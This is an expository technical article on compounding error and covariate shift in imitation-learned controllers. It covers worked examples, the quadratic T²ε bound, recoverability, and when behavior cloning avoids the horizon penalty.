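# Compounding error and covariate shift when an imitation controller runs in closed loop

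## How a copied controller can match the original and still fail

Imitation learning trains one controller to reproduce the actions of another controller or a human operator. Engineers use it to teach robots and cars from demonstrations, and to replace a neural network, which is hard to verify, with a simpler controller that a verification tool can handle. The copy may match the original on almost every recorded state and still fail when it takes over, because its own actions then determine which states come next. Small errors can carry the system to states where nobody compared the two controllers. Researchers call the change in states *covariate shift* and the resulting growth of error *compounding error*.

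The *plant* is the system under control, such as a drone, a car, a cart with a pole balanced on it, or a simulation of one of these. Its *state* is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as positions and speeds. A *policy* (or controller) is a rule that maps the current state to an action. In general, it assigns a probability to each possible action (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). A *deterministic* policy, such as an ordinary decision tree, returns one fixed action per state. The *original policy* is the one to be copied, here usually a neural network, and is also called the expert, oracle or teacher. The *surrogate* is the simpler policy trained to copy it, also called the learner, student or imitator.

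A policy runs in *closed loop* when each action changes the state that the policy receives next. For example, a steering policy that turns slightly too far left changes the view it uses to choose its next turn. An image classifier doesn't have this feedback, because its label for one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. A *rollout* is one closed-loop run from a starting state, and its *horizon* T is the number of control steps.

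The *state distribution* of a policy is how often each state occurs while that policy is in control. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines it as the average of the state distributions at steps 1 through T. It depends on the plant, the starting states and the policy, so two policies that control the same plant from the same starting states will generally have different state distributions. Copied controllers run into trouble because of this difference.

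### Why engineers copy a network before verifying it

A verification tool tries to prove that no run of the closed loop ever reaches an unsafe state. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method, in which the tool starts with the whole set of allowed starting states and repeatedly pushes it through the controller and the plant, rounding outward so that no possible state is left out. If the set never touches the unsafe region, the controller is safe. With a neural network in the loop, the tool must at every step bound the network's output over a continuous region of inputs, which takes a lot of computation. For ReLU networks, the most familiar kind, exact verification of input-output properties is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast as the network grows. *Learning Verifiable Control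 Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) adds that complete verification of a neural control loop may be intractable even when the loop is safe. A decision tree is much easier to verify because it divides the state space into finitely many boxes and, in its simplest form, assigns one action to each. The tool can then split its set along the box edges and apply a single exact action to each piece.

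Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama gave this motive in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), which presented VIPER, a method for extracting trees from networks. They argued that trees can grow to represent quite complicated policies while keeping a structure that existing tools can check, and they used one such tree to prove that a controller never loses a toy version of Pong. Other researchers extract short programs instead of trees. Engineers can also verify the network directly with logic solvers, mixed-integer or semidefinite programming, or bounds propagated through its layers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) surveys these methods.

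Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained neural policies for teams of simulated drones, copied them into trees with about 1,800 decision nodes each, and passed the trees to PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events such as collisions. The trees chose the same action as the networks on 97.9 percent of 20,000 held-out state-action pairs. Bastani and colleagues intended the tree itself to run the plant, whereas Farooq and Iqbal use the tree as a stand-in to draw conclusions about the network. In both cases the engineer wants to know how closely the two policies behave in closed loop, which agreement on held-out pairs does not measure.

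### Error on whose states?

*Imitation error*, written ε, is the average disagreement between surrogate and original over some distribution of states. For a choice among a few discrete actions, disagreement in a state is 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. For continuous actions such as a force or a steering angle, it is the size of the difference. The average has no meaning until one says which states it covers, and there are two natural candidates:

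- error on the original's states = average disagreement over the states that occur when the original is in control
- error on the surrogate's own states = average disagreement over the states that occur when the surrogate is in control

*Behavior cloning* is the straightforward way to train a surrogate. An engineer runs the original, records the states it visits and the actions it takes, and fits the surrogate to those pairs by ordinary supervised learning. In Santana's account of the procedure, the recorded rollouts become one list of state-action pairs. The training program shuffles the list and minimizes the average loss over it. The fit ignores the order in which the states occurred, so training no longer treats the task as a control problem. The fit reduces error only on the states the original visits. A good score on a held-back fifth of the recordings shows only that the surrogate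 generalizes to more of those states, because the held-back pairs come from the same rollouts of the same policy.

The engineer cares about the second average, the surrogate's error over the states it visits when it runs. Ross and colleagues treat this as the true objective and explain why it is hard to minimize directly. The distribution of those states is unknown until someone runs the surrogate, and it shifts whenever the surrogate changes. Even if the loss is convex at each state, the objective becomes non-convex because the states depend on the policy. Their remedy, DAgger, collects the original's actions on states that the surrogate visits.

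Even specialists can easily confuse the two averages. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates a theorem from Ross and colleagues but averages the error ε over the states the surrogate visits. The theorem itself averages ε over the states the original controller visits, which makes it a considerably different claim.

Error on held-out data and error in closed loop can also move in opposite directions during training. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) trained a neural surrogate by behavior cloning on a simulated plant with a horizon of 32 steps and tested successive checkpoints in closed loop. The loss on held-out data from the original kept falling, while the closed-loop error, measured as the largest drift along a direction in which the original does not move, kept rising.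 Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss alone would therefore have selected the one that performed worst in closed loop. They had built the plant to be hard to imitate, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does in practice.

### Two surrogates with the same error

A plant with a single number as its state is enough to see the mechanism. Let y be the deviation from some target value, say a temperature that ought to stay constant, and let v be the control action. At each step the plant moves from y to

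y' = 1.2y + v

Without control (v = 0), a deviation grows by 20% at each step. The original policy, v = -0.7y, gives y' = 0.5y, so every deviation halves at each step. Suppose a deviation beyond 1 is unsafe.

An engineer now records the original, but starts every demonstration at y = 0. The original outputs 0 there and the plant stays where it is, so the original's state distribution has all its weight on that one point. Every recorded pair is state 0 with action 0, however many rollouts the engineer collects and however long they run.

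Take two surrogates:

- Surrogate A: v = -0.7y + 0.001
- Surrogate B: v = 0.001

Surrogate B is a decision tree with a single leaf. A tree-learning program can produce only this kind of tree from these data, because it needs at least two different input values to place a split. The offset of 0.001 stands for any small inaccuracy, such as rounding in the stored output. At y = 0 both surrogates output 0.001 where the original outputs 0. Both therefore have an error of 0.001 on the original's states, and no test on recordings of the original can tell them apart.

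Each surrogate now controls the plant from y = 0. Both first apply 0.001, which moves the plant to y = 0.001. Here the original would apply -0.0007. Surrogate A applies -0.0007 + 0.001 = 0.0003, so its error is still 0.001, and the plant moves to 0.0012 + 0.0003 = 0.0015. Surrogate B applies 0.001 again, so its error grows to 0.0017, and the plant moves to 0.0022.

From there the two runs separate. Under A the plant obeys y' = 0.5y + 0.001. The state that maps to itself under this rule is 0.002, and the distance to it halves at each step, so A settles at 0.002 and stays there. Under B the plant obeys y' = 1.2y + 0.001. After t steps the state is 0.001 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2^2 + ... + 1.2^(t-1)), and the sum of that geometric series gives

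y after t steps = 0.005(1.2^t - 1)

| Step t | State under A | State under B | B's disagreement with the original in that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 0.0260 | 0.0192 |
| 20 | 0.0020 | 0.1867 | 0.1317 |
| 29 | 0.0020 | 0.9841 | 0.6898 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | 1.1819 | 0.8283 |

B crosses the safety limit at step 30. For the first ten steps or so an observer would hardly notice anything wrong.

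The last column shows where the failure comes from. If δ is the surrogate's action minus the original's action in the current state, the plant moves to 0.5y + δ, where 0.5y is the state the original would have produced. For A, δ is exactly 0.001 in every state, and halving y at each step keeps the accumulated effect small. For B, δ is 0.001 + 0.7y. The 0.7y term is the correction that the original would have made and B omits. It grows with y, so a larger deviation causes a larger error, which causes a larger deviation. Over the states in which B chooses its first 30 actions, its error averages about 0.135, roughly 135 times its error on the original's states.

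*Covariate shift* is a difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy encounters in use ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). In the example, the training data contain only y = 0, but when B is in control the state reaches 0.001, 0.0022 and eventually 1.18. The correct action for each state is still -0.7y. A shift does not always cause failure. A's state also drifts, from 0 to 0.002, without harm because A's rule is still nearly right there.

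*Compounding error* is growth of the closed-loop error beyond the sum of the single-step errors, because early errors cause later ones. Thirty errors of 0.001 add up to 0.03. B's final error is nearly forty times that, while A's is 0.002 because its loop keeps shrinking the effect of past errors. Control theorists call this property stability. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a surrogate is sufficiently smooth and its own loop is stable in a strong sense, it can do worse in closed loop by at most a fixed multiple of its error on the original's states. But low error on those states does not ensure a stable loop.

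Removing the 0.001 offset from B changes only when the failure starts. B becomes v = 0, which has zero imitation error on every recorded state. But it applies no correction, so a single disturbance of 0.0001 grows by a fifth per step and passes the limit of 1 at step 51.

An engineer who knows the plant would immediately reject B, because 1.2 is greater than 1 and B does nothing to reduce it, but learning methods are often used without a model of the plant. Simchowitz and colleagues use a stronger version of this construction in two dimensions. Their demonstrations run along only one direction, and two different plants with two different originals produce identical recordings. Any linear surrogate that fits the recordings makes at least one of the two plants diverge. They note that if the plant were known, the learner could be restricted to surrogates that keep the loop stable.

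### Other reasons why a copy goes wrong

In the example, the copied controller causes its own covariate shift. The plant is the same in training and use, and if the engineer puts the original controller back, the plant stays at y = 0 as it did in the recordings. Spencer and colleagues call this feedback-driven covariate shift and credit Pomerleau (1989) with first observing it in imitation learning. They illustrate it with a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. The training inputs include the driver's previous action, and since drivers who are braking usually go on braking, the rule "brake if you were braking" predicts the recorded actions almost all the time. In use, the car brakes once by mistake. That action becomes part of the next input, the policy brakes again, and the car gets stuck in a loop that no driver demonstrated.

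Researchers disagree about why imitation policies fail. De Haan and colleagues argued in 2019 that the policies mistake a correlate of the driver's action for its cause. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner in those experiments observes every relevant variable, so there is no hidden common cause. They attribute the failure to too little data or too limited a policy, and say that feedback then magnifies it. They grant that a hidden common cause would do damage even with unlimited data.

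A change in the outside world also produces covariate shift, but it affects the original controller too. If a new load raises the growth factor of the example plant from 1.2 to 1.8, even the original, with its -0.7y, yields y' = 1.1y and slowly diverges. If operators instead start the plant at 0.5 rather than 0, the original handles states that are missing from the recordings, while B passes the limit at step 4. Farooq and Iqbal, for example, start their drones at uniformly random positions and warn that clustered or adversarial starting positions could have a different safety profile. An engineer can tell the two kinds of shift apart by running the original again under present conditions. If it visits the same states as before, the copy caused the shift.

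A surrogate may also belong to a *model class* (the set of all policies that the training program could return) that is too small to contain the original. Researchers call the assumption that the class contains the original exactly *realizability*. It fails for trees with a constant action in each leaf, because no such tree can equal v = -0.7y. But B's collapse does not require realizability to fail. The class of straight lines, v = ky + b, contains both the original and B, which has k = 0. Recordings at y = 0 determine b but not k, so a line-fitting program could also return B. Spencer and colleagues call the realizable case easy and recommend collecting as much data as possible, provided that the data cover all the relevant states. More recordings at y = 0 would never meet that condition.

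In the reverse case, the demonstrations cover the whole range from -1 to 1, and a tree divides that range into 200 leaves of width 0.01, each with the original's action at the middle of the leaf. This tree matches the original exactly at 200 points and is off everywhere else by up to 0.0035, more than three times B's recorded error. In closed loop from y = 0, the halving still works, and the deviation never exceeds 0.007. A model class that is too small sets a minimum error, but when the training data cover the range well, that error is at least visible in the test score. For example, a one-leaf tree trained on the same range would show an average error of 0.35.

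Santana lists limited model capacity together with finite data, randomness in the plant, noisy sensors, delays and imperfect demonstrations as the sources of deviation between learner and expert. Any of these can cause the initial 0.001 deviation in the example. Whether it stays at 0.001 depends on how the surrogate behaves in nearby states.

### What an error probability means for a deterministic surrogate

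Ross and colleagues describe a classifier that "makes a mistake with probability ε". For a decision tree copying a deterministic network, that probability comes from the choice of state, because in any given state the tree either always agrees with the network or always disagrees. The value of ε is the chance that the tree errs on a state drawn at random from a specified distribution. This equals the share of visited states, each counted as often as it occurs, in which the tree picks the wrong action. In Farooq and Iqbal's test, 97.9 percent agreement means that the tree disagreed with the network on about 420 of the 20,000 held-out pairs.

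A deterministic surrogate repeats its error every time it returns to the same state. Suppose a robot moves on a circular track with 1,000 positions, and the original controller always moves it one position forward. The surrogate does the same everywhere except at position 500, where it stays put. On the original's states, the surrogate's error is 1 in 1,000, since the original spends equal time at each position. If the surrogate instead made errors at random at that rate, the robot would lose about ten steps in 10,000 and otherwise keep going round. But the deterministic surrogate, starting at position 0, reaches position 500 after 500 steps and stays there. Over 10,000 steps it chooses the wrong action 9,500 times, an error of 95 percent on its own states. If the plant is also deterministic, every rollout from the same start gives the same result, so a hundred successful rollouts from one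 start carry no more information than one.

Engineers sometimes model the fixed error as random for convenience. In Farooq and Iqbal's PRISM model, the controller takes the tree's action in each leaf with a probability equal to the share of held-out samples there whose labels match it (0.94 on average), and otherwise picks another action at random. They do not claim that this gives a conservative estimate. When they set all these probabilities to 1 as a check, the computed collision probability fell only from 0.3 to 0.25 percent, so the simplification seems to have had little effect in their grid world.

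The disagreements between tree and network were also very unevenly spread. Of the states where the two differed, 68 percent had three or more neighboring drones within communication range, but only 7 percent had another drone within two cells, where a wrong move could mean a collision. Farooq and Iqbal give this as the reason the collision figures for tree and network were so close. If the disagreements had been concentrated near other drones, the figures could have been quite different, even with the same 97.9 percent agreement.

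## The quadratic bound and the cost of one mistake

Suppose a decision tree disagrees with the original network in 1 of every 1,000 states that the network visits (ε = 0.001), and each run lasts T = 100 steps. If the tree's mistakes in control were independent, we would expect Tε = 0.1 mistakes per run. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes this as the number we would hope for. The general guarantee in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) is weaker by another factor of T, or T²ε, because errors compound.

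### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about cost. Each step of a run has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if two drones are too close together and 0 otherwise. J(policy) is the expected total cost of a run of T steps under that policy. The imitation error is the 0-1 kind, which counts any difference between two actions as 1, however small. If ε is the surrogate's average 0-1 error on the original's states, then

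J(surrogate) ≤ J(original) + T²ε

As Ross and colleagues restate it, the inequality holds for every cost function within those limits, so the engineer doesn't need to know the true cost. The original can be bad at its task, and the surrogate's model class doesn't have to contain it. In practice, though, the 0-1 error restricts the theorem to discrete actions. In the temperature example, the offset of 0.001 is enough to give surrogates A and B a 0-1 error of 1, so the theorem's bound on the extra cost is T², more than any run can incur.

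For the proof, let ε_t be the probability that the surrogate would choose a different action from the original in the state that the original reaches at step t. Since ε is the average of ε_1 to ε_T, these probabilities add up to Tε.

1. Start both controllers in the same state and expose them to the same random disturbances. As long as they choose the same actions, their runs are identical.
2. The runs can first separate at step s only if the surrogate disagrees with the original in the state that the original has reached at step s. This has probability at most ε_s. The probability that the runs have separated by step t is therefore at most ε_1 + ... + ε_t.
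3. Before the separation, the surrogate incurs exactly the original's cost. After it, the surrogate may be in states that ε doesn't cover, so each step may cost 1 where the original's step costs 0. The expected extra cost at step t is at most ε_1 + ... + ε_t, which is at most Tε.
4. Adding up T such steps gives T × Tε = T²ε.

The last two steps of the derivation round up. Without the rounding, an error at step s counts once for each of the T - s + 1 remaining steps, including step s itself. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the bound is εT(T+1)/2, or about half of T²ε. The cost reaches the full T²ε only if the errors come at the start. For example, suppose T = 100 and the surrogate chooses a wrong first action in 10% of runs but makes no other errors. Its average error is 0.1/100 = 0.001. If a wrong first action leads to a cost of 1 at every step, the expected cost is 0.1 × 100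 = 10, which is exactly T²ε. If the surrogate instead makes its errors at the last step, the expected cost is at most 0.1. The average error is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how much the timing of errors affects the cost.

The total cost of a run can't exceed T, so the theorem is informative only when ε is below 1/T. Farooq and Iqbal's tree disagrees on 2.1 percent of held-out pairs, so the theorem stops being informative for it at 48 steps, assuming that the pairs represent the states their network visits. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 1 over 1,000 steps, the surrogate must disagree in no more than one state in a million.

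### A plant where one mistake is permanent

A small example shows that costs of this size do occur. The plant is either normal or failed. While it is normal, the controller receives one of 1,000 equally likely sensor readings at each step, independently of earlier readings. The original responds correctly to all of them, so the plant stays normal and the cost is 0. The surrogate is a tree that responds wrongly to exactly one reading, so its error on the states the original visits is 0.001. A wrong response costs 1 and makes the plant fail. The plant then stays failed for the rest of the run, at a cost of 1 per step, whatever the controller does.

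The probability that the surrogate has made its mistake by step t is 1 - 0.999^t, which is also the expected cost of step t. The expected cost of a run is therefore the sum of these values from t = 1 to T. The table compares that cost with the cost for two milder plants that return to normal by themselves. "Lasts 10 steps" includes the step in which the surrogate makes the mistake.

| Horizon T | Theorem's limit T²ε | Failure is permanent | Failure lasts 10 steps | Failure lasts 1 step |
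|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 40 | 18.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 9.9 | 1.0 |

When failure is permanent, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the cost, because a longer run gives the surrogate more chances to make the mistake and more steps afterward in which cost accumulates. By 1,000 steps the surrogate has failed in most runs, and the growth slows because no run can cost more than 1,000. In the other two plants, going from 100 to 200 steps only about doubles the cost. The original never leaves the normal state in any of the three plants, so testing the surrogate on the original's recordings gives an error of 0.001 for all three and doesn't reveal the difference in cost.

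Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the quadratic factor with the same sum, grouped by the time of the first error. The first error occurs at step t with probability ε(1-ε)^(t-1). If the surrogate never recovers, it incurs loss at all T - t + 1 steps from t to T. The expected total loss is at most on the order of T or T²ε, whichever is smaller.

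Researchers had published examples of quadratic growth before that. Kääriäinen (2006), whose result Ross and colleagues report, studied a program that predicts each element of a sequence from the previous one. In training it receives the correct previous element, but in use it receives its own last prediction. With a training error of ε, the expected number of mistakes over T predictions can be

T/2 - (1 - (1-2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

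This formula applies to a sequence of binary elements in which each error turns right predictions into wrong ones and the next error turns them back. At ε = 0.001 it gives 4.7 mistakes for T = 100 and 17.7 for T = 200, close to the values in the permanent-failure column. So while errors are rare, the growth is quadratic even though a second error cancels the first. Over very long sequences, about half of the predictions are wrong.

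Ross and Bagnell's own example is an imitation problem in which

J(surrogate) = (1 - εT) J(original) + T²ε

This example has the same form as the case above in which all errors come at the first step. With probability εT the run goes wrong from the start and costs T, and otherwise it costs the same as the original's run. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning would learn this example perfectly from a single recorded run, so the surrogate would incur no extra cost. The example proves that a surrogate with error ε can cost as much as T²ε more than the original, but not that a sensible training program would return such a surrogate.

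### Recoverability

The three plants in the table differ only in how long a mistake keeps adding cost. Ross and colleagues measure this with a number u, the *recoverability*, which is the most that one action can add to the expected cost, compared with the action the original would choose, if the original controls the rest of the run. The maximum is taken over every step t, every state that the surrogate can reach at step t, and every action. Despite the name, a large u means that recovery is poor. At T = 100, u is 100 when failure is permanent, 10 when it lasts ten steps and 1 when it lasts one.

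With this number, they prove a second bound:

J(surrogate) ≤ J(original) + uTε

Here ε is the 0-1 error on the surrogate's own states. In the T²ε bound it is the error on the original's states.

The proof uses hybrid controllers that let the surrogate control the first few steps and the original the rest. For a run of three steps, write S for a step under the surrogate and O for a step under the original. The hybrids lead from OOO, the original alone, through SOO and SSO to SSS, the surrogate alone. The difference between the two ends is

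J(SSS) - J(OOO) = [J(SSS) - J(SSO)] + [J(SSO) - J(SOO)] + [J(SOO) - J(OOO)]

This is a telescoping sum, so the intermediate terms cancel. In the middle bracket, the surrogate controls step 1 in both hybrids, so both reach step 2 with the surrogate's state distribution. The original controls step 3 in both, so they differ only in which policy chooses the action at step 2. The costs are equal if the two policies agree in that state, and the cost rises by at most u if they disagree. The bracket is therefore at most u times the probability that the policies disagree at step 2 of the surrogate's own run. A run of T steps has T such brackets, and their disagreement probabilities add up to Tε, so the total is at most uTε.

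One factor of T has become u because the two kinds of error are measured on different states. Error on the original's states gives no information about the surrogate after the runs separate, so the T²ε proof has to assume that every step after the first mistake, up to T steps, incurs the full cost. Error on the surrogate's own states already includes the later mistakes, so the proof needs to count only each mistake's own consequences, which add at most u to the cost. However, this error is harder to make small. As surrogate B showed, fitting recordings of the original is not enough, and the engineer needs a method such as DAgger.

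A wrong action can at worst ruin the whole run, so u is at most T, and T²ε is also a valid bound when ε is the error on the surrogate's own states. Spencer and colleagues' version of the theorem, which averages over the surrogate's states, is therefore true. But it is weaker than uTε whenever the original can recover, and an engineer who has tested only on recordings cannot use it.

### When the original can recover

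Ross and colleagues name two situations in which u stays small however long the run is. In one, a step costs 1 if the surrogate disagrees with the original and 0 otherwise. Once the original takes over after a wrong action, there are no further disagreements, so u is at most 1. The bound then reduces to the definition of ε, under which the surrogate disagrees Tε times on average over T steps.

In the situation that matters more to an engineer, the original controller takes over after a mistake and within a few steps brings the plant back to roughly the states it would have been in anyway. The mistake then adds cost only during those steps. Ross and colleagues express this through *mixing*, which is how quickly the effect of a system's starting state fades. If the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a factor of e^(-δ) at each step, u is of the order of 1/(1 - e^(-δ)), the sum of the geometric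 series 1 + e^(-δ) + e^(-2δ) + ... For example, if a mistake adds a cost of 1 at first and its effect halves at each step under the original controller, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., which never exceeds 2.

Recoverability depends on the original as well as on the plant. Suppose the original is a neural network that steers a car, and the car drifts toward the edge of its lane. A good driver could easily bring it back, but a network that has never seen the road from that position may steer the car further off, which makes u large. Recordings of the original in normal operation don't reveal this, because u depends on how the original acts in the states that the surrogate reaches.

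When a mistake is irreversible, u is of order T, and low error on the surrogate's own states gives little protection. Suppose the tree in the permanent-failure plant agrees with the original whenever the plant has failed. The two then disagree at most once per run. At T = 100, the tree's error is about 0.00095 on its own states, slightly below its error of 0.001 on the original's states, but its expected cost is still 4.9. With u = 100, the bound uTε is 9.5, only slightly tighter than the T²ε bound of 10.

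Rajaraman and colleagues consider plants with a finite number of states |S| and a learner that has N runs to learn from. The learner may even control the plant during those runs and ask the original for the right action in every state it visits. They prove that for any learning method, there is still a plant and a deterministic original for which the expected extra cost is at least of the order of |S|T²/N. This is because the learner has to guess in states that no run has visited, where it doesn't know what the original would do or where each action would lead.

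Behavior cloning already achieves this order when the original is deterministic. Its expected error on the original's states is at most on the order of |S|/N, and multiplying by T² gives the same expression. So in the worst case, asking the original for more labels doesn't help, and doubling the horizon takes about four times as many runs for the same guarantee. Avoiding the quadratic factor requires further assumptions or information, such as a known model of the plant.

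### Runs without a fixed end

Many controllers run indefinitely, so there is no T to put into the bound. Reinforcement learning usually handles this with a *discount factor* γ, a number just below 1, and multiplies a cost t steps later by γ^t. The weights 1, γ, γ², ... add up to 1/(1-γ), the *effective horizon*, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. The weights can also be read as probabilities. If a run ends with probability 1-γ after each step, γ^t is the chance that it continues beyond t steps, and its average length is 1/(1-γ).

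Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, extend the quadratic bound to this setting. They count rewards instead of costs and assume that no reward is larger than R_max in size. For deterministic policies, their analysis gives

value(original) - value(surrogate) ≤ 2 R_max ε / (1-γ)²

where value is the expected discounted reward and ε is the 0-1 error on the original's states, with later states weighted less in the same way. The two factors of 1/(1-γ) enter at different points in the proof. First, Xu and colleagues show that the surrogate's distribution of state-action pairs differs from the original's by at most ε/(1-γ). The measure of difference is *total variation*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. They then convert this gap into reward, and since the weights of all steps add up to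 1/(1-γ), the second factor appears. With costs between 0 and 1, the same argument gives ε/(1-γ)², which is T²ε with the effective horizon in place of T. In the permanent-failure plant with γ = 0.99, the limit is 10 and the expected discounted cost is 9.1.

The paper's main theorem measures error by KL divergence, another way of comparing two probability distributions, and its bound contains √ε. The bound is useless for comparing a deterministic tree with a deterministic network, because the KL divergence is infinite in any state where the two output different actions.

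To show that the quadratic factor is unavoidable, Xu and colleagues use a plant in which the first action leads to a state with a reward of either 1 or -1 at every step from then on. The original picks the good action with probability 0.9 and the surrogate with probability 0.85. Xu and colleagues leave out the theorem's square root when they compare it with this example, so the example doesn't establish that the KL version is tight. But it fits the total-variation version almost exactly. With γ = 0.99, the starting state has a weight of 0.01, so ε is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The bound then allows a gap of 10, and the actual gap is 9.9.

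In tests on three simulated locomotion tasks, with only three recorded runs of the original for each, behavior cloning did worse than generative adversarial imitation learning as the effective horizon, 1/(1-γ), grew. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains the surrogate to match the original's distribution of state-action pairs, and its bound is linear in the effective horizon. With many recordings, behavior cloning was competitive again because the imitation error was very small.

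Bagnell recommends reading T in all these bounds as an effective horizon, which may come from a discount factor, from mixing, or from how long the effects of one mistake can last. In a physical plant, mixing and the duration of a mistake depend on the plant and its controller, but a discount factor only sets the weight given to later costs, unless it represents a real chance that the run ends. With γ = 0.99, a drone crash at step 500 has less than 1 percent of the weight of a crash at the start, even though the damage is the same.

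## When the horizon penalty disappears, and what that assumes

The T²ε bound has one factor of T because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, and another because that mistake can add cost at every later step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that behavior cloning avoids one of these factors if the model class contains the original policy and a single policy covers all time steps. The number of recorded runs it needs then grows linearly with T if every step can add cost, and doesn't grow with T if the total cost of a run has a fixed limit.

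### Counting runs instead of steps

Let q be the probability that a run of the original contains at least one state in which the surrogate would choose a different action. A run with one disagreement counts the same as a run with fifty. If a whole run can cost at most R, then

J(surrogate) ≤ J(original) + Rq

As in the T²ε proof, two deterministic controllers produce identical runs until they first disagree. A run without disagreement therefore has the same cost under both, and the cost of any other run is at most R higher.

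The same argument shows that q doesn't depend on which controller is running. The two runs coincide up to the first disagreement, so the surrogate's run contains one exactly when the original's does. Foster and colleagues call this symmetry perhaps the most critical step of their proof, because it lets an error measured on recordings apply in closed loop without an extra factor of T. The per-step error ε does depend on the controller. On the circular track, the surrogate was wrong in 0.1 percent of the states the original visited and 95 percent of the states it visited itself. But q is 1 with either controller in runs longer than 500 steps, because every such run reaches position 500.

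Since q is at most Tε, the new bound is never worse than T²ε when each step costs at most 1 (R = T). It becomes much better if training makes q small. Suppose the class consists of M deterministic policies, one of which is the original. The training program can then find a policy that matches all N recorded runs at every step. A wrong candidate with disagreement probability q matches them all with probability (1-q)^N, which is at most e^(-qN). Adding this up over M candidates gives, with probability at least 1-δ,

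q ≤ ln(M/δ)/N

The horizon doesn't appear in the bound on q. With a million candidates, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.01, q is at most 0.018. If the only cost is 1 for a collision that ends the run, the expected extra cost is also at most 0.018, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can cost 1, that bound rises to 1.8 for 100 steps and 18 for 1,000.

The older analysis gives a bound that is too loose by a factor of T because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. Per-step error after N runs may be as large as ln(M/δ)/N, but only when the errors are concentrated in a few runs that are wrong at almost every step. The extra cost reaches the order of T²ε only when the errors are spread thinly over many runs, and such errors show up in the recordings about T times sooner. In the example above, the older bound on the extra cost over 100 steps is 184, which is more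 than any run can cost.

The surrogate may still be badly wrong in states that the original never visits. If starting states and disturbances during deployment follow the same distribution as in the recordings, the surrogate is unlikely to reach those states, so the guarantee holds. The temperature controller that always outputs 0, for example, has q = 0 but fails after one small disturbance of a kind missing from the recordings.

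### The logarithmic loss

The counting argument covers deterministic surrogates that fit the data perfectly. Many surrogates output probabilities instead, and engineers usually train them with the *logarithmic loss* (log loss), the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the recorded action. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.01. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the policy with the lowest total loss makes the complete recorded runs most likely. A loss computed step by step can therefore control an error over whole runs.

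Foster and colleagues measure that error with the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' distributions over runs, which equals 2q when both policies are deterministic. They show that minimizing log loss brings this squared distance below 2 ln(M/δ)/N, and that the extra cost relative to a deterministic original is at most 4R times the squared distance. Together, these bounds give the same result as the counting argument, apart from the constants.

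They also argue that imperfect training does less harm under log loss than under a loss that counts wrong actions. A leftover training loss of e adds about Re to the bound under log loss but can add RTe under the error count. The comparison depends partly on units, since they total the log loss over a run but average the error count over its steps. If training leaves the same log loss at every step, the total grows with T, and so does the bound.

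When the original chooses its actions at random, the number of runs needed can again grow quadratically with the horizon T. Foster and colleagues construct a case with costs at every step in which any method needs on the order of T² runs, even if there are only two candidate policies and the method can query the original. An engineer copying a neural network can usually avoid this case by always taking the network's most probable action, as Foster and colleagues did in their experiments.

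Those experiments used Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and the Atari game BeamRider, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. The researchers scaled the rewards so that the original controller's average total reward was the same at every horizon, then recorded its runs and trained a new network on them with log loss. For a given number of recorded runs, the gap between copy and original stayed roughly constant in Walker2d as the horizon grew, and shrank slightly in BeamRider. They suspect that it shrank in BeamRider because longer runs contain more state-action pairs.

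The gap did grow with the horizon in two other tasks, clearly when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets and slightly in a simple driving game. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the originals, which must be more complex for longer tasks. An indirect measure of complexity, based on the size of the network's weights, rose much more for the bracket task than for driving. In all four tasks, they gave the copy the same architecture as the original so that realizability would hold. The experiments therefore don't test a copy that is too small.

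### Why another proof still gives T²

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, even in a realizable setting, every learning method can do worse than the original by an amount of order |S|T²/N. In the plant they use, the original's action always leads to a new random state, and any other action leads to a failed state from which the plant never returns. Most states are rare, each drawn with probability 1/(N+1). At any given time step, a particular rare state is missing from all N recordings with probability about 37 percent, and in that case the learner has to guess the original's action.

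Letting the learner query the original controller doesn't help. If the learner tries its own action and gets it wrong, the plant fails and the rest of that run contains no useful information. The learner does best by following the original controller throughout, which produces the same data as N recordings.

The key assumption is that the original may follow a different rule at each time step. Knowing the correct action in a state at step 5 then gives no information about the correct action in that state at step 6, and N runs provide only N observations of each step's rule. If a single rule holds throughout, every run provides T observations of it, and a state with probability 1/(N+1) is almost certain to appear in the recordings. Making the rare states T times rarer could keep them out of the recordings again, but the surrogate would also encounter them T times less often, and |S|T²/N would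 fall to |S|T/N.

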